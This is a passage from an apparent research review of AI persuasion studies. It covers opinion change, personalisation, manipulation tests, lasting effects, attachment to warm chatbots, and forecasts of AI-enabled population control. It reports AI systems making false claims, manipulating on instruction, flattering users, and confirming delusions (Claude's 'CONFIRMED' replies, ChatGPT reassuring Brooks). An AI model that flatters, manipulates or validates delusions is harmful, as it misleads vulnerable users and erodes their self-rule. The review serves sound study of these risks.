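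There is some evidence against claim density as a full explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models with 19,145 people, using the same instruction to provide information. In their first experiment, the instruction made little difference to most of the models and made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. GPT-4.1 won over an extra 17.1% of participants with a plain instruction to persuade, but only 12.7% with the information instruction. Telling a model to argue from facts evidently isn't always the best way to make it persuasive, though this doesn't refute the theory, because an instruction to provide information is not a measure of how many claims a model makes.

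Researchers also don't yet know why more claims help. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given listener cares about. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating the claims themselves.

### False claims and vigilance

In the contest with experts, people barely noticed when a persuader made false claims. The researchers fact-checked the claims by automated web search and asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the suspicion of lying was 0.05, close to the zero expected from guessing. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people changing their opinions and feeling they had learned a lot.

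This is a problem for the theory that people are hard to fool, though a smaller one than it first appears. The checks that Sperber and colleagues described depend on what the listener already knows about the subject and the speaker. Someone who hears an unfamiliar statistic about housing from an anonymous stranger has little to compare it with, and little reason to check it, since nothing in her life depends on her opinion of a housing policy.

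Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may also have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. If vigilance takes time and effort, a persuader can get past it by making claims faster than people can examine them.

The results are harder to reconcile with Mercier's broader claim that mass persuasion nearly always fails, or works mainly on people who already agree. The AI had a larger advantage over human persuaders among people who initially opposed a proposal, and it persuaded about half of them to change sides, at least for the moment. People who already agreed had less room to move, which may explain part of the difference.

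It could be reasonable to change one's mind in these conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' levers study, fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. A person who hears a dozen new and mostly true reasons to support a policy may be right to support it a little more. But a careful listener would also consider what the persuader had left out, and give a one-sided list less weight. A shift of 13 points in 14 minutes suggests that many people did not discount the list much.

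The same study found that changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama model to invent information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. That increase is too small to settle whether false claims help, but the researchers found no sign across all their experiments that false claims worked better than true ones.

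So a persuader may have little need to lie, and people have little ability to notice when it does. This matters most for the two parts of the motive to regain power that are beliefs about whether people lack self-rule and whether they could recover it. Few people can inspect the institutions these beliefs concern. An AI system could make dozens of claims about how decisions get made, some of them false, and a listener might come away feeling well informed.

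### Voters and candidates

People are easy to persuade about policy proposals, because many have hardly thought about them, but much harder to persuade about presidential candidates, as the field experiments on campaigns showed. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election.

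*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the models moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten participants in those two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day.

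The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning doesn't protect people completely. This also means that the effects might differ in a real campaign. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai worried about the uneven accuracy of the models, which made more false claims for Trump than for Harris even when instructed to stay truthful.

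One of the referees who reviewed the manuscript of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* for Nature noted that people willing to talk politics with a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than most voters. Another remarked that a drop in a supporter's rating from 100 to 98 doesn't matter on election day, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale. The referees also pointed out that the manuscript did not measure whether anyone voted or donated differently.

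Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with advertising. The AI models raised support by 20.3 points for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower university fees, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. The models increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video the team had tested earlier.

A short video had an effect of 13.5 points in this experiment, whereas the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues studied moved voting intentions by less than a point. People know far more about presidential candidates than about university fees, but paid participants also watch the whole video and answer questions a moment later. AI's effect of about 13 points on policy opinions therefore isn't directly comparable with the tiny effects of real campaigns. It is fairer to compare AI with human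 persuaders in the same experiment, where AI has usually had the larger effect, by a factor of less than three.

### Whether it helps to know the listener

Many people fear that an AI system could use a person's data to find the argument that works on that person alone. Researchers disagree about how much this personalisation adds. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the literature and calls the findings conflicting.

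In the largest test, personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. The accepted version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three ways of giving a model information about its listener. In the simplest, the model saw the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers trained models on people's attitudes and nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

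Other researchers have reported much larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 900 people debated either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had a success rate of 64.4%, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than a human's. Those two numbers express the same result, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are 1.81 to 1, or 81% better than even. The human in this comparison had no personal information, so the result combines the effect of personal data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human.

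Experiments with written messages that readers cannot reply to have produced mixed results. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. Simchon and colleagues found that political advertisements matched to a reader's personality were only slightly more persuasive, as *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) notes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

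Some of the conflict probably comes from what researchers measure. People may rate a tailored message as more persuasive without changing their minds any further, which is why *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. Another likely reason is that a conversation is already personal. A chatbot can learn a listener's objections from their first reply, so demographic data may add little useful information. A printed appeal can't adjust to replies, so a good guess about the reader could help more.

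There is little evidence for any general conclusion about personalisation. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used it. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that tailoring messages to personality and moral values might work better than tailoring them to demographic facts. No persuader in these experiments had the kind of knowledge about a person that a spouse or an old friend has, or that an assistant might gather over years of daily use.

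### Opinions and actions

In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the versions of the AI persuader that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, probably because extra facts change opinions further but do not make people more likely to act. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with changes in their support for the petition and at -0.15 with changes in signing. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

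The second experiment also compared eight ways of getting people to act. These included stirring emotion, helping people plan when and how they would sign, starting with a small commitment and building up to a larger one, and describing what a signature would achieve. One version could combine all of these. Every approach raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The combined version raised it the most. Giving information about the issue raised it the least, although this was the most effective way to change opinions. The researchers conclude that getting people into the conversation may matter more than the choice of technique.

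These actions were real but required little of people, who entered their name and email address on a campaign website or gave away some of a small bonus. The persuaders wanted people to act, whereas a ruler would usually want them to do nothing. Getting a sympathiser to sign takes little more than a reminder and an opportunity. None of the experiments tried to get someone who wants to protest to stay at home, which is a different task. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, so some of the persuaders were recruiting people to a cause that would have given voters more say.

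Information about what a signature would achieve led to more signatures than information about the issue. The researchers therefore instructed the AI persuader in the charity experiment to explain what a donation achieves.

### When the AI tries to manipulate

In most of these experiments, researchers asked AI models to persuade with evidence. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers tested a model that used dishonest methods on request. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked with the model, Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards with one-sided information.

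Some participants talked with a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Others talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. In the conversations about policy, the first model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%.

The manipulative model was not clearly more persuasive than the model that avoided deception. On public policy, both models changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but the difference between the two models was too small to detect. On investments, the manipulative model was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them or getting people to stake their own bonus. On supplements, it reversed more preferences than the other model or the cards did,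 and the other model was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

DeepMind's researchers conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how often it succeeds. Someone who wanted to control a population may therefore often succeed with honest-looking argument, and may gain nothing from crude pressure, as one would expect if people react against pressure they can see. But the test covers eight techniques that a judge could identify in single messages, so it would not capture a persuader that told the truth for a year and lied once.

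Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Nearly all the other experiments recruited participants in Western countries, so their figures may not apply elsewhere.

The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told everyone so at the end, so a follow-up could hardly have shown whether a preference for one of the supplements lasted.

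### What remained months later

The September 2026 survey reached 2,782 people, about two thirds of those who had discussed policy, five to ten months after their conversations. The table compares the results with those of other follow-ups.

| Conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Time elapsed | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, policy proposals (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
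| Humans, policy proposals (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable | 5 to 10 months | 5% |
| AI, gifts to charity (2026) | 21.3 pence | not detectable | about 4.5 months | – |
| GPT-4o, political issues (levers study) | – | – | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI, US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 2 to 3 points | – | over a month | about a third |

At the follow-up, the AI persuaders were still 1.5 points ahead of the humans (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), but most of their earlier effect had disappeared. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up. People who had talked with AI were as likely to respond to it as people who had talked with humans, so differences in who returned probably don't explain the result.

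The fading seems to slow down over time. If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, as GPT-4o's did in its first month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a tenth of a point after five months. The follow-up found 1.9 points, mostly after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it fits the idea that people forget most of a conversation quickly and keep a small part of it for a long time.

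An average can't show how the lasting change was spread across people. Everyone might have kept 1.9 points of it, or one person in seven might have kept the full change while the others went back to their old opinions. Either result would be a failure for a ruler who needed to win over nearly everyone.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to explain a conspiracy theory they believed in and had an AI model answer their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. People may find a good answer to their own reasons easier to remember than a list of somebody else's reasons. Other sources would also support the AI's correction afterwards, whereas a false claim about who governs would lack that support while people could still check it. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI can also talk people into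 conspiracy theories.

The part of the effect that remained after ten months suggests that people weren't merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since someone who had raised a rating to please a persuader would have little reason to keep it up that long. It also counts somewhat against the worry that AI produces shallower opinions than human persuaders do, since the AI's effect lasted at least as well as theirs.

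If 40% of the change survived each month, the total change from monthly conversations of this strength, like those in the town with the automated manager, would level off at about 21 points. But by the tenth conversation, most of the good arguments would no longer be new. None of the one-conversation experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one of the questions they would study next.

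### The limits of these experiments

Everyone in the AI experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. People who join paid surveys may be more patient and more open to argument than people who don't, and they read the messages because reading them was the task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and his colleagues cite evidence that, in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message matters more than its quality. This supports Mercier's point about limited attention, though hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week.

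The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so AI's lead over them may not extend to a friend, a doctor or a teacher. But a chatbot that someone had relied on for years might gain the same advantage of familiarity, so the experiments could either overstate or understate AI's lead.

In each conversation, people heard from one persuader and no opponent. In an election, the other side would have its own AI models, and voters could read the news. Two equally good persuaders might largely cancel each other out, as campaigns seem to do close to a general election. A ruler who controlled the AI systems would face no such opponent, so the one-sided design is fairly realistic for that case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that companies supplying the best models could decide which positions the models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access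 to them.

Most important, the experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, signatures, and payments of a few pounds at most. Moving from 40 to 53 on a question about housing requires no sacrifice, and a person can do it without changing anything she wants. She may want affordable homes throughout and change her mind only about how to get them. Many of the 37 claims in a typical conversation were presumably about costs and consequences, which matter to that choice of means. Facts are much less useful for changing a desire that isn't a means to something else.

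Even on policy questions, just over half of the people who had opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking with the AI. The AI was the best persuader yet tested in such an experiment, and nobody argued the other side.

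## Weeks of contact with chatbots, in trials and in everyday use

Most of the change in opinion from a single conversation with a persuasive AI had faded within ten months. But people who rely on a chatbot for advice return to it, often daily, and ask about marriages and quarrels at work as well as housing policy. The effects of these repeated conversations might accumulate and change people's values, character or desires.

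### A small study of moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5.

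Forty-seven people rated the acts again about two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

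Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The evidence for this is weak, since they could not distinguish the later ratings from those given straight after the conversation, for either leniency or strictness. Ratings of the neutral acts also drifted down. Subtracting that drift from the change in the leniency row gives 0.47 points both straight after the conversation and two weeks later, so that effect lasted but did not grow. The strictness effect grew by about a quarter of a point, but this was in 26 people whose later ratings varied widely.

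The design also makes regression to the mean a concern. A student who rates an act 8 in a harsh mood will probably rate it lower two weeks later, whoever she talks to in between. Since the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion. The neutral acts wouldn't reveal it, because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled it out, but a trial that randomly assigned which way the chatbot argued would be more convincing.

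Small studies also tend to produce exaggerated estimates. Teng and colleagues chose their sample size to detect large effects. If the true effect is modest, a study of this size will usually fail to detect it, and will detect it mainly when chance has inflated the estimate. After removing two outliers, they found an overall difference between the two chatbots two weeks later that chance alone would match or exceed about one time in 23. The direction of the effect is plausible, since larger experiments have found that AI models change opinions, but its size is very uncertain.

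Calling this a change in moral values is also a stretch, because someone can become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness. In the overall comparison, the chatbot's effect on how much punishment people wanted had disappeared after two weeks.

### Values and traits

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and, after each one, to complete a standard questionnaire on how important different values were to them. Most participants could discuss the second dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and their instructions did not mention any values. A control group instead read a fixed set of considerations written by AI.

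People who had talked with a chatbot shifted from social towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the control group. The increase was mainly in self-enhancement, the importance people place on achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

Rahman and colleagues think a conversation temporarily brings some values to mind without changing a person's lasting priorities. More deliberate attempts might have a more lasting effect. The researchers cite a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's values. In one, a 30-minute exercise still had a measurable effect four weeks later.

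Chatbots from three rival companies moved people in almost the same direction without being instructed to. A bias shared by several companies' products could reach far more people than a bias in one company's products. But a ruler who wanted people to stop caring about power would not have chosen this bias.

The clearest case of a lasting change in a trait comes from Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*. Psychologists usually treat intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, as stable. In the trial, 400 people had one conversation each. For half of them, an AI model explained the idea, asked them to apply it to situations and had them come up with examples from their own lives. The other half talked about something unrelated for the same length of time.

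Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. Among the 346 people who answered again fourteen days later, the difference was still 0.19. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group, so the conversation clearly helped roughly one person in ten.

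This sample is large enough to trust that the scores changed. It is less clear what the change means, because people rated their own humility after a lesson on why humility is good. Someone could have learned to answer as a humble person would without behaving any differently. Two weeks is also too short to judge durability, and participants cooperated with an aim most of them presumably approved of. Even so, asking people to supply their own examples may help a change last, as it seems to have done when canvassers invited voters to recall times they had been judged.

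### Repeated conversations

None of these studies involved more than one persuasive session, so they cannot show whether the effects of repeated contact accumulate. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help answer this. In spring 2025, Italian adults talked with one of four AI models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same subject every week, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation of ten exchanges, they said how far it had changed their views.

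*Talk2AI* is a dataset for other researchers to analyse. Carrillo and colleagues assigned the models at random, so researchers can use the data to compare them. The study had no control group without chatbot conversations, so a change over the four weeks could come from the chatbot, the news or practice with the questions. Participants also judged for themselves how much they had changed, and they may have judged badly. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered (29%) remain in the final data. If people who found the chatbot tiresome left early, those who stayed would seem more receptive than Italians in general.

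Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, in another it had a profile of the user, and in a third it had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on continued contact than on personalisation. This suggests that familiarity matters more than data about the user, though the study had no control group for the effect of time because every group talked to a chatbot.

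Talking to a chatbot can also make people more willing to do it again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen AI. But those who talked to AI became more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human.

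Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to a chatbot for five minutes a day. Their preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were about personal matters. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence, and people who initially trusted the chatbot more became more dependent. The two accounts appear to describe the same trial, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

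### Liking and wanting

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how weeks of contact with a chatbot affect what people want. A sample of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks between April and June 2025. A third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

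The researchers made five versions of the same model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, so that users couldn't change its assigned manner through conversation. They also randomly assigned users to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

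Kirk and colleagues studied whether liking a chatbot and wanting it could diverge, as they do when a gambler keeps playing but no longer enjoys the game. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating, from 0 to 100, of how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

On average, liking and wanting diverged. In the first conversation, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but after 20 conversations the gap was 4 points, because the warm ones had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, slightly faster with warmer chatbots. People also felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

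The evidence that people came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that they came to enjoy it less, because it depends mainly on one question. Most of the rise on that question came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. They might have felt the same about the end of any pleasant routine, especially one that paid £12 an hour. But pay can't explain why people with warmer chatbots were about 6 points sadder on average, since the researchers paid everyone the same.

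Individual results are also less striking than the average suggests. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The lower observed figure means that wanting and liking tended to rise and fall together. The warmer chatbots did increase the share of people with the dependency pattern, by about one additional person in 23, and by one in 11 when people also talked about personal matters. These figures count any rise or fall, however small.

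On their last day with the chatbot, daily users with warmer chatbots rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. These results fit the idea that the effect of warmth builds with repeated contact, but they could also reflect how recently each group had used a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues did not follow up with the daily users, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

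A better comparison is the choice both groups made straight after their last conversation, either to finish the study or to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to them.

People were most attached to moderately warm chatbots, and the most effusive version put them off. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment. This suggests that a maker can't deepen attachment indefinitely by making a chatbot friendlier, though the result is weak evidence about subtler methods. A month of daily contact did not measurably improve people's mental health or social life.

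### Conversations with Claude

Trials last weeks and exclude most of what people do with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these. An AI model discarded conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then grouped similar cases without reading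 the users' words.

In a mild case of potential belief distortion, a chatbot might fail to correct a mistaken statistic, while in a severe one it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The most common type of severe potential was for distorting beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

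Signs that harm had already happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they had typically sent a message the chatbot wrote and regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since people seldom return to tell a chatbot that its advice caused harm.

The severe rates are rough estimates. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a person might still call a "severe" case moderate. Even a small error rate can also distort the measured rate of a rare category. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05% of all conversations, about two thirds of the measured rate for severe distorted beliefs. And 76 severe conversations in 100,000 could come from 76 people or from four who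 return many times, with no way to tell which from single transcripts.

In the worst cases, users typically brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, asked the chatbot to confirm it, and built on the confirmation they got. The chatbot seldom invented the distortion itself. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of approval than average, as did those in which someone had apparently come to believe something false. People disapproved more when they regretted an action.

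Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or people became more willing to confide in a chatbot.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu without warning. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next month, and protests began again. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that figure excludes free users who would have chosen it if they could.

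The protests show that some people wanted a particular chatbot enough to campaign for it, which a rating on a scale cannot show. Kirk and colleagues cite similar reports of distress after companion apps closed or changed. But the protests don't measure how common such attachment is, because contented users had no reason to post. Some people complained only because they preferred GPT-4o for their work. Others may have been lonely before they began using it, and the chatbot may have met a need they already had.

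### Reports of delusions

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. By 2025 newspapers were reporting cases. The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him. He began to doubt it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

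Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in records of conversations with Claude. In some, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them, or that they were prophets. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result, and most expressed no regret.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized with psychosis after heavy chatbot use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

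That number doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. By published estimates, roughly four people in a thousand have a psychotic disorder in a given year, so any group of 800 million would include about 3 million of them. Many would talk to a chatbot about their fears if they had access to one. People at the start of a manic episode also sleep little and talk a lot, so long conversations could be a result of the illness as easily as a cause of it. Telling which came first would require knowing what happened to similar people who didn't use chatbots, and neither the transcripts nor the hospital records include them.

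Brooks's case is somewhat better evidence of cause than a total is, because the transcript records the order of events and the belief weakened once another source contradicted it. This resembles the reality testing that restored most released prisoners to their earlier views. But reporters chose the case because it was dramatic, and one case can't show how often this happens.

Controlled trials can miss rare harms. If daily use brought on a delusion in one person in 5,000 each month, a trial of 2,028 people would probably contain no cases. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable harm to mental health in their trial, but daily use could still seriously harm a small number of vulnerable people.

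### Whose aim the changes served

The wish to keep talking to a chatbot is the nearest thing here to an engineered desire. Kirk and colleagues deliberately produced it in their trial by making some chatbots warmer, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments it arose even in people who had asked for a human. The desire is real but mild on average, and no trial has tracked it after contact ended. The moral judgements and humility scores changed in a direction that researchers had chosen, but neither is a motive to act.

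Outside the laboratory, a company that earns money from use benefits when people want to come back, even if it doesn't intend to make them dependent. If it trains its models on users' approval of short exchanges, the training will favour whatever pleases people at first, which is when Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots have their greatest advantage. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to reward Claude in training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

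The attachment to GPT-4o did not serve OpenAI's aims very well either, because it made the product harder to withdraw and moved users to organise against a company decision that affected them. The delusions served nobody's aims. They varied with each person's fears and hopes, whereas a ruler would need nearly everyone to lose the same desire.

So weeks of contact can change what people want, but no study has shown anyone choosing a desire in advance and then producing it through everyday chatbot use. Testing this would require a persuader with one fixed purpose, months of contact and a follow-up after the contact stopped. Kirk and colleagues' trial partly met these requirements. Each week, the chatbots discussed with participants a moral dilemma and whether to give some of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have kept those results for a separate paper, which could show whether chatbots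 more easily persuade people who have grown attached to them.

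## Whether a superhuman persuader could end the wish to regain power

A superhuman persuader is a system that changes minds more effectively than the best human persuaders. The AI models of 2026 already meet this definition in written conversations with strangers, where they shifted opinions by about 4 points more than coached champion debaters did. An advantage of that size would not make a population content to be ruled. People who fear that outcome usually imagine either a persuader far better than today's, or one only slightly better that people trust, consult every day and can't check against anything else.

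### Influence that only needs renewing

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a persuader that acts as a trusted daily adviser. She argued that it does not have to change anyone permanently, as long as people trust it enough to prefer its advice to other sources and return before the effect wears off.

Almost every persuasive effect that researchers have followed for months has shrunk, but if Barnes is right, this matters less than it seems. A campaign has to pay to reach a voter again, while a chatbot that someone opens every morning can try again at no extra cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* takes a similar view. Its follow-up found that AI's lead over humans was much smaller months later, and it suggests that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

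Barnes thought human persuaders were limited mainly by how little personal attention they could give. An AI companion could spend as much time with someone as a spouse does. That might give it a lot of influence, but many people still reject their spouse's politics after decades of marriage.

Renewal also depends on trust, which a single outside source can break, as Gemini did when it cast doubt on Allan Brooks's mathematics. Barnes expected people to shut out such sources themselves and listen only to their own group's AI, for fear that another group's would manipulate them or their children. At worst, she wrote, society might split into sealed-off ideological groups or settle into stable authoritarianism. She also thought there was probably a point of no return, after which the people controlling persuasive systems could take over any attempt to check whether AI was truthful. Anyone who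 had adopted a truthful assistant before then could use it to filter out manipulation. She judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

### How the forecasts of 2021 have fared

Barnes described three systems and estimated the probability that each would be feasible early. She counted a system as early if about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce it at least a year before AI could make plans spanning months, as a chief executive does. She called the numbers very made-up.

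| System | What it would do to about half of the people who used it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Win more of their trust than other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie | 15% |
| Companion | Form a bond within months and influence their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Become the adviser they trust over friends on things they can't check, and filter much of what they read | 30% |

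Nobody has run the experiments that would settle these forecasts. A warning did not fully protect the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments from persuasion, but their views shifted by only a few points, which is far from making the model their most trusted source. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people became mildly attached to warm chatbots, but the trial did not show whether this changed their opinions. The forecast about the assistant looks closest to coming true, but nobody seems to have counted how many people trust a chatbot more than their friends.

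Barnes also sketched how the world might look after five years. In her pessimistic version, 30% of young single people would regularly talk to an AI companion. In her optimistic one, perhaps 5% of people would use romantic chatbots and feel embarrassed about it. Kirk and colleagues' figures for companionship use in Britain measure something too different to show which version was closer to the truth.

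One of her predictions has held up well. She expected assistants to learn to argue for whatever their users already believed, because users would reward them for it. Users' approval produced much the same result in the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. This is dangerous, but it would not obviously help a ruler. An assistant that confirms what people already want would strengthen the wish for self-rule in anyone who had it. To weaken the wish, someone would have to train the assistant to argue against it even when users disapproved, or find a way to make users enjoy being talked out of it.

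### The arithmetic of renewal

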